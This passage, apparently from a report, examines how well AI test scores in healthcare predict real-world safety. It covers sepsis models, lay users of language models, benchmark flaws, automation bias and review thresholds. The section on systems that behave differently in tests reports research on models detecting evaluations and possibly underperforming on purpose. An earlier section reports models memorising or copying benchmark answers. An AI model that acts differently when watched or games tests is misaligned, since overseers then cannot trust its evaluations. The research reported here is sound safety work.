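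Salako and Muhammad also describe earlier work that uses conservative Bayesian calculations to set the pace of a deployment. A company starts with limited use and expands as safe operation makes it more confident that the next stage will also go well. This limits the number of people at risk while there is little evidence of safety. Utah's phases are similar, but they use fixed numbers of cases.

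### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Researchers can sometimes learn from a language model test in which nothing goes wrong, because they can measure how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each request in a test would produce a harmful answer, even if the model had refused it. They found that the highest of these probabilities rise fairly regularly as the number of requests grows.

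Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. With ten times as many requests, the exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. A developer could then expect a problem after release even if it had never seen a harmful answer in testing.

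Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is precise enough to help decide whether a model needs more work, but not to show that it meets a strict pass mark. In their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. It also assumes users will send the same kinds of request as the test contained, and the researchers did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

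Another approach is to make the rare failure happen more often and then correct for the increase. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to create a less safe version, then collected harmful answers from it. They weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, compared with the unsafe version. For example, if the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely to give an answer, that answer counted as one-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Ruling out a rate above that with the rule of three takes 30,000 samples without a failure.

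Such methods can miss failures too. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a related technique that searches for inputs that trigger a rare output. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero, although the true probability may not be. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid building a second model. They use signals from inside the model to identify unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure, and repeatedly shift their sampling towards them.

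These techniques are most useful when a computer can recognise a bad answer, because researchers need to check thousands of answers. A program can usually detect whether a model has explained how to make a dangerous chemical. Judging whether a prescription renewal was harmful is much harder if that depends on a kidney test the patient never had, and sampling more answers from the model won't provide the missing result.

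## Whether a validation score holds where the system is used

Even a precise score may not hold at a clinic with different patients, staff or equipment, and adding more test cases of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. IDx-DR, for example, gave no result for 37% of the inpatients at a German hospital that used it without eye drops.

### A different hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score and recalculates it every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. (An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss at telling patients with sepsis from those without it, and 1 is perfect.)

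*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. The model's AUC there was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and with alerts set to go off at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It still flagged 6,971 patients, of whom only about one in eight had sepsis. The alerts identified 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

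Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic used billing codes, while the Michigan team looked for clinical signs such as failing organs. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition is not the one that matters to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on the order can look accurate in the records without giving a useful warning.

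Definitions probably don't explain all of the variation, because results also varied a lot within single studies. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies of the model and found an average AUC of 0.65. One of those studies covered nine hospitals in the same network, where the AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

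Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients, and reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. This time the results supported the developer's figure, and the new version outperformed the old one in all four systems.

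| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which alerts catch 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The operating threshold did not transfer between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of sepsis cases. Precision also depends on how common sepsis is, which is why MetroHealth had the best AUC but more false alarms per true alarm than Oregon.

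The last row matters because the model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available. If those patients count as missed, Michigan's 60% sensitivity drops to about 42%. A hospital with a faster laboratory would be able to use the same model to score more patients before they developed sepsis.

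### Different users

Language models do very well on medical exams, but members of the public who ask them for advice may leave out a symptom or ignore the right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (preprint April 2025, published in *Nature Medicine* February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford tested how much this matters.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search.

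| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People with a language model chose the right course of action about as often as people without one, and did worse at naming a relevant condition.

Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of the conversations, partly because people did not tell them enough. In a sample of 30 conversations, the person gave incomplete information at the start of 16 and added symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also mentioned about two conditions per conversation, most of them wrong, and people were not good at picking out the right one. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told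 to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about a topic while people using them scored below 20% on the matching scenario. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and its results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

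The study's models date from 2024. Today's are much stronger and may be better at asking about missing symptoms, so the gap could now be smaller. The participants were also acting out a written case, and someone who is really ill might describe the symptoms better or, if frightened, worse. But the study is good evidence that a score for a model alone can't replace a score for the model and its users together.

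A test with users can be fairly cheap. The participants got £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, and data collection took eight weeks. The doctors' and researchers' time would add to the cost, but a company that plans to give medical advice to the public should be able to afford it.

### Dangerous cases hidden in the average

Suppose a clinic tests a system that looks for skin cancer in photographs. All 1,000 patients in the test have skin cancer, but only 50 have melanoma, a type much more likely to spread and kill.

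| | Patients | Caught | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing cancers | 950 | 920 | 30 | 97% |
| Melanoma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

The system has an overall sensitivity of 95% but misses two in five melanomas. Sensitivity is an average over everyone who is sick, so it can be high even when the system misses many cases of a dangerous subtype, just as accuracy can be high even when the system misses many sick patients.

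If missing a melanoma is 50 times as bad as missing a slow-growing cancer, the 20 missed melanomas cause 1,000 of the 1,030 units of harm. Catching 20 more slow-growing cancers would raise overall sensitivity to 97% but remove only 2% of the harm.

The average sensitivity also changes with the mix of patients. At a specialist clinic where 30% of the cancers are melanomas, the same system would have a sensitivity of about 86%. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that a similar effect explains part of the variation in the performance of Epic's sepsis model. The model probably works better for patients who arrive with sepsis than for those who develop it in hospital, whose cases are more complex.

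Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, looked at dangerous cases separately. The audit combined 30 symptom descriptions in Japanese with invented patients to make 24 mild, 24 intermediate and 24 urgent cases. For each case, a general-purpose language model chose one of ten actions, from watchful waiting to calling an ambulance. It still underrated some urgent cases even under settings that made its answers more consistent. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency* reports a similar pattern in a respiratory study of GPT-5.5 and two other models, which gave many accurate and safe answers but made major errors, particularly in acute and high-risk cases.

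Measuring accuracy on a small group of patients also takes a large test. If the true sensitivity for melanoma is about 90%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 melanomas. If melanomas are 5% of skin cancers, that means testing about 2,800 patients with skin cancer, unless the clinic deliberately recruits people with melanoma, as the IDx-DR trial recruited extra high-risk patients. Harada's 24 urgent cases were enough to find a problem, but even with no errors on them, the upper bound on the error rate would have been about 12%.

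Checking results by group only helps if someone thinks of the right groups. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those that followed from how common sepsis was. That is reassuring about those groups, but the researchers did not separately analyse sepsis that develops in hospital, so their comparison can't show how well the model detects it. If many groups are tested, about one in 20 will look unusual by chance at the 95% level, so it is better to choose the groups where errors would be most dangerous before the test.

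### Tests that measure something else

A score can hold for every hospital and every group and still measure the wrong ability. Doctronic's 99.2% agreement, for example, came from urgent care, but Utah needed to know how well the system handled prescription renewals. Construct validity is how well a test measures what people take it to measure.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks, or standard tests, from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

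| Feature of the benchmark | Share |
|---|---|
| Its creators defined what it was supposed to measure | 78.2% |
| They gave evidence that it measured this | 53.4% |
| They reported uncertainty or used a statistical test | 16.0% |
| It used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were also contested, such as that of "harmlessness". The reviewers give the example of a no-calculator maths exam, which uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score on it doesn't show that a model can handle harder numbers. The review covered academic benchmarks, and a hospital's own test may be better or worse. But benchmark scores normally come without a confidence interval, and a buyer who sees such a score can't tell whether the result is borderline.

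Two tests of the same property can also give different results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests with the same stated subject often ranked the models quite differently. Some of the tests may be bad, or a word like "bias" may cover several separate things. The first explanation seems likely for BBQ, a test of social bias, because its accuracy score tracked the models' results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model, so a model could appear less biased largely because it reasons better.

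SWE-bench Verified shows how a respected test can lose its value. It has 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI helped create the benchmark, but its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting the scores.

One reason was that many hidden tests rejected working code. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Those made up 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every sound problem might have scored only about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

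The other reason was that models had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI tested models from three companies, including its own, and each could reproduce an official solution or exact details of some problems. Bad tests make a model look worse than it is, while memorised answers make it look better. A company that reduced its checks on AI-written code because the score had gone up might have mistaken memorisation for better coding ability.

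OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then found that it had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. Some of the hidden tests let incomplete code pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the answer from the project's history.

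Audits like this can be expensive. For SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks. A hospital could run a much smaller audit, for example by asking a few clinicians to read 50 test cases and judge whether a good answer would pass and a dangerous one would fail. This would catch obvious faults in the test, but not memorised answers. To avoid those, the hospital needs cases that have never been public.

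### Systems that behave differently in a test

Test questions often look different from real requests, and a language model that detects the difference may respond differently. This is another problem for language models, though probably not for an eye-screening system. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a model might even do badly on purpose in a test for a dangerous ability.

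Researchers have since found that models can often tell tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports measurements on six open-weight models, whose internal workings outsiders can examine. In all six models, internal signals separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7, which is well above chance but far from perfect.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models often recognise when they are being tested. It is harder to say which models do this best, because the ranking could change depending on which model had written the examples of ordinary use. A question that worked well with one model could also do little better than chance with another.

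Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one recent study in which reasoning models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. In another study, researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. They could then adjust its internal activity to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. So recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, but the size of the effect in any given model is uncertain. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

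This uncertainty makes the rule of three less useful in high-stakes settings. If a model behaves more safely in tests than in use, 7,500 test cases without an error put an upper bound on its error rate in tests but may be weak evidence about its error rate with patients. Developers can make tests more realistic or look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test, but a hospital that buys access to a model usually can't examine its internal activity. The hospital can still collect evidence from real requests while doctors check the answers.

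### Local checks

Many scores do transfer. Patel and colleagues compared the AUC that Epic reported for several of its models with the average in outside studies.

| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, for planning end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
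| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |

The deterioration model did almost exactly as well as Epic had reported. The end-of-life model did much worse than reported, although Epic's figures for it were the highest of the five. A hospital could hardly have predicted this from Epic's scores. Even the deterioration model's scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 across groups of patients and hospitals, so a good average from outside studies doesn't replace a local check.

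| Check | What it can establish | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Local validation: run the system on the hospital's past cases | How well it would have scored on these patients, and which operating threshold suits them | Analysts' time, and reliable answers for every case |
| Silent trial: run it on current patients but hide its outputs | Whether the score holds with live data, before anyone acts on it | Weeks or years of waiting, during which patients get no benefit |
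| Monitoring: keep measuring after launch | Whether performance changes as patients, staff or software change | Permanent staff time, and some harm before anyone notices a decline |

How long the first two take depends heavily on the size of the hospital. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs about 370 patients with sepsis. Michigan's hospital, with roughly 8,000 encounters a month, could collect them in five weeks. A hospital with 200 encounters a month and the same rate of sepsis would need almost four years. It could pool its data with similar hospitals, but would then have to assume that the result holds at each of them.

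In a silent trial, a model receives real requests, so little distinguishes the trial from ordinary use, and the trial can't influence treatment. But some systems can't run silently. Doctronic's system interviews patients, and their replies depend on what it asks. The nearest equivalent to a silent trial is the first phase of Utah's trial, in which patients talk to the system and a physician approves the result. The hospitals that tested Epic's new sepsis model had a different problem. They already relied on alerts and could not switch them off, so they ran the old version silently while the new one alerted staff.

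Once staff act on a system's output, its accuracy becomes harder to measure. An alert may prompt a doctor to order tests and antibiotics, and the definition of sepsis that Wong, Currey and colleagues used depends partly on those orders. This could make the alerts look more accurate than they are, though the effect was probably small, since sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch. Successful treatment could make the alerts look less accurate, because an alert would look like a false alarm if doctors prevented the sepsis it predicted.

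Monitoring also needs an independent check on the system's results. A clinic that sends home everyone with a negative eye scan won't learn whom it missed unless a specialist examines some of them. Suppose it re-examines 50 of 1,000 such patients each year, and 1 in 40 of those sent home has disease the system missed. The clinic should expect to find about one missed patient. If the miss rate doubled, it should expect two or three, which it could easily mistake for chance.

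These checks can address much of the severity view's distrust of test scores when errors are common enough to count. A hospital has a much better reason to reduce checking if the system has done well on its own patients, including the highest-risk groups, and with the people who will use it, than if the system has only done well on a vendor's benchmark. A single hospital will seldom have enough cases to measure very rare errors.

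A hospital also has to act on what it learns. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

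## Whether human review makes a high-scoring system safer

In the break-even formula, the value of a review depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch, which the main examples so far set at half. Each of the three views also depends on that share. People who want performance to set the level of oversight assume that reviewers add little once a system rarely errs. People who want severity to set it assume that reviewers will stop enough dangerous errors to justify the cost and delay. The staged approach relies on reviewers even more, because they protect patients early on and their corrections are the evidence for reducing oversight later.

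### Automation bias

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper, describes how to measure automation bias (excessive reliance on a machine's output) by counting the cases in which someone makes a correct judgment, sees a wrong output and switches to it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the effect was very large. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

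| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of the drop may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice, since correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column. But even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong, so a hospital can't assume senior staff will catch a system's mistakes.

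Training in AI doesn't solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Those offered advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those offered error-free advice. Explanations may not help much. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations of each recommendation did not remove the effect.

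The result was much better in a recent trial with a real system. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings that pathologists made with AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and in 12 of those (10%) the pathologist adopted its error and gave a less accurate diagnosis than without the AI. That count excludes any wrong outputs that pathologists may have accepted in cases they would have got wrong anyway. Assistance improved diagnoses more often than it made them worse.

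Reviewers' catch rates vary too much for an organisation to rely on a figure from someone else's study. An organisation that assumes a 50% catch rate could greatly overestimate its own reviewers, or underestimate them.

### Policies that assume review works

Governments often require a human to take part in automated decisions without evidence that this helps. Ben Green examined 41 policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He found that 20 restrict decisions made with no human involved, 14 stress that officials may use their own discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them assume human involvement helps, but that most research contradicts this, finding that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

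People who review a system's results can trust it too much or too little. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed that its matches were right about three times as often as they were. If two officers share that overconfidence, the EU's requirement for two people to confirm a match adds less protection than it seems to. American judges have often overruled risk scores that favoured releasing a defendant. This kept more people in jail before trial, and judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

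Green worries that such policies fail to help and also do harm. Assuming that a human will catch a tool's mistakes, an agency may adopt one it would otherwise have rejected. When a mistake gets through, the vendor and the officials who chose the tool can blame the reviewer.

This is a good argument against trusting untested human review, but it doesn't show that people can't review algorithms. Green mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many errors made by a screening tool. In the lung trial, the AI's mistakes also rarely made a pathologist's diagnosis worse.

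### Humans and AI together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together performed. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers used AI agents to do a similar analysis of 420 newer papers, all on generative AI. The table gives the average differences in performance, measured in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. A negative number means the combination did worse.

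| Humans and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

AI usually helps people, but the two together usually do worse than the better of them alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people outperformed the AI, but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54 standard deviations.

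In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

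The more a system outperforms its reviewers, the more likely they are to make its average results worse, which complicates the case for having a human check a very accurate system because the stakes are high. Trials with doctors point the same way. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the diagnostic reasoning of physicians with access to GPT-4 was not significantly better than that of physicians with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself, according to *AI Consilium*'s summary. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

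However, these comparisons do not weight errors by severity. A reviewer who wrongly changes 20 trivial answers and stops one fatal dose lowers the system's accuracy but may still make it safer. The experiments also varied greatly, and in the 2026 analysis only 171 of the 1,955 results included how the AI performed on its own. The averages give good reason to doubt that review helps by default, but they can't show whether it helps in a particular clinic.

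### How experts combine their judgment with a machine's

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) investigated why experts gain so little. In the study, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients with the AI's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. A panel of five specialists supplied the reference answers.

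The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates led radiologists to move their own towards them, but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave disease a very low probability and worsened when it gave an intermediate one. For example, a radiologist who is rightly convinced that a patient's lungs are clear may start to doubt it after seeing the AI put the probability of disease at 40%.

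Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes behind this. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the estimate as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were looking at. If a harmless shadow misleads both the radiologist and the AI, the radiologist sees the AI's agreement as confirmation, even though the same shadow caused both errors.

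The clinical history made the radiologists slightly more accurate, and the AI did not have it. A reviewer can therefore add more by using information the system lacks than by rechecking the same data. In Doctronic's pilot, for example, giving physicians the patient's health record would probably improve safety more than adding a second physician who sees only what the system has gathered.

Perfect use of both sources would have outperformed the AI alone, but the radiologists didn't achieve this, so Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimate. The best split may be different today because the AI was an older image classifier and the reference answers were expert opinions rather than confirmed diagnoses. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for a "division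 of labor", as reported in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

### Why rare errors are the hardest to catch

A high-scoring system makes few errors, so each one is harder to find. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the wrong outputs and rejects 2% of the correct ones. The table shows the results for two systems over 10,000 cases.

| | System wrong in 1 case in 10 | System wrong in 1 case in 1,000 |
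|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 1,000 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects | 500 | 5 |
| Correct outputs that the reviewer rejects | 180 | 200 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 74% | 2% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns. Most rejections of the worse system's outputs catch errors, but with the better system, the reviewer rejects 40 correct outputs for every error caught. If each rejection replaces the system's answer with the reviewer's, reviewing the better system adds 195 errors overall.

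Human review may still be worthwhile if a mistaken rejection does little harm. Suppose the reviewer checks patients whom an eye-screening system has cleared, and a rejection means an appointment with a specialist. If a missed patient is again counted as 50 times as bad as a needless referral, the five catches prevent 250 units of harm and the 200 needless referrals cause 200, so the review prevents slightly more harm than it causes. That would not be true if a rejection meant stopping someone's heart medicine. Review of a very accurate system is therefore safest when the reviewer can only make the outcome more cautious, for example by asking for another test.

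A reviewer will probably get worse at catching errors as they become rarer. Someone who reviews 100 outputs a day from the better system will meet an error about once every two working weeks and catch one about once a month. Nearly every time the reviewer doubts the system, it will turn out to be right, so it becomes reasonable to trust it more and look less closely. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes an influential account by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributes automation bias to how people divide their attention. A reviewer with other work to do will give less attention to something that almost never goes wrong.

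The experiments on automation bias provide little evidence of how large this effect is. The suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong in 30% of the later cases, and the lung AI was wrong in about 2%, which is still 20 times as often as the better system in the table. The pathologists also knew they were in a trial, which may have kept them more alert than they would be in routine work.

### The MASAI trial

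The best evidence on reducing human review in a high-stakes setting comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues tested whether AI could replace many of the second readings (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the usual two readings or screening with AI.

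In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. Some were visible on the mammogram and others grew later.

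| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers (over 2 cm or advanced) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists had 44% less reading to do in the AI group. If every woman would otherwise have had two readings, that means about 112 readings per 100 women instead of 200, so only about one woman in eight got a second reading.

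The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than usual, and the top of the interval is just inside that margin. The result is good evidence that AI-supported screening did not miss many more dangerous cancers, but the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline could be due to chance.

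The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Most of the extra 80 cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Sensitivity also improved for invasive cancers, which makes it less likely that the extra cases were all harmless, but longer follow-up is needed to know how much patients benefited.

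The trial doesn't support removing radiologists altogether, because one still read every mammogram and made the decision. It also can't separate the effect of fewer second readings from the effect of the AI's help in finding cancers. Perhaps two radiologists with the same help would have done even better. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez notes that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. A clinic with newly trained readers might get worse results, particularly if they share the weakness of the inexperienced readers in the mammogram experiment.

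MASAI, a Swedish programme, fits the staged view best. It removed much of the second reading but kept a human decision in every case, and the researchers measured harm to patients rather than agreement with doctors. The study included more than 100,000 women and took nearly five years from the first screening to the published result. Few organisations could run such a study, and many would be tempted to replace the AI system before it ended.

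### Choosing which outputs to review

A system can also help identify which of its outputs need human review. Suppose Systems A and B each handle 1,000 cases and send their 100 lowest-confidence cases to a reviewer, who corrects 90% of the errors in those cases.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 97% | 95% |
| Errors in 1,000 cases | 30 | 50 |
| Errors among the 100 reviewed cases | 6 | 40 |
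| Errors left after review | about 25 | 14 |

System B makes more errors than System A but is safer to use, because most of its errors are in the cases it sends to the reviewer. System A gives most of its errors high confidence scores, so no one checks them. A small advantage in accuracy can easily matter less than how well a system flags the cases it is likely to get wrong.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, turned this idea into a test for AI agents. They work mainly at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. The method has three phases:

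1. Run the agent on cases with known answers, and record both whether each answer is right and how confident the agent says it is.
2. Use some of the cases to find the cheapest rule for deciding which answers a human must review. The rule has to reach a chosen reliability for the agent and reviewers together.
3. Fix the rule and test it on the remaining cases. It passes only if the lower end of the confidence range for reliability is at or above the target.

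The separate cases in phase 3 guard against choosing a rule that happened to suit the cases in phase 2. Chatrath and colleagues also aimed 5 percentage points above the target when choosing a rule. Across the targets they tried, 95% of the rules passed with that margin, compared with 46% without it.

The study tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits of past patient records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to find the evidence, apply the clinical standard and give a verdict with a confidence level. The table shows results for a reliability target of 76%. AUC here measures how well an agent's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

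| Agent's model | Accuracy alone | AUC of its confidence | Share reviewed | Reliability with review | Lower end of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% (fails) |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review and was still less reliable. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well an agent's confidence identified its errors. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five confidence levels in the whole test, and no rule based on them reached the target without sending every case to a human.

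Confidence levels that identify errors better don't always reduce the amount of review needed to meet a particular reliability target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence levels identified its errors better, yet 61.9% of its cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's. Qwen's confidence levels did not allow a cut-off close to the target, so its rule sent more cases to review than necessary and reached 87.4% reliability. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

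The most important weakness is that no clinician reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, which is better than any agent did on the cases it kept. More review therefore always improved the results, although the experiments with real people suggest that it often doesn't. The cases that an agent is unsure about may also be harder for doctors. They do report that reviewers would need to be 68% accurate for Sonnet 5's rule to pass and 81% accurate for GPT-5.4's. A hospital could measure its own clinicians against those figures before it relied on the rule.

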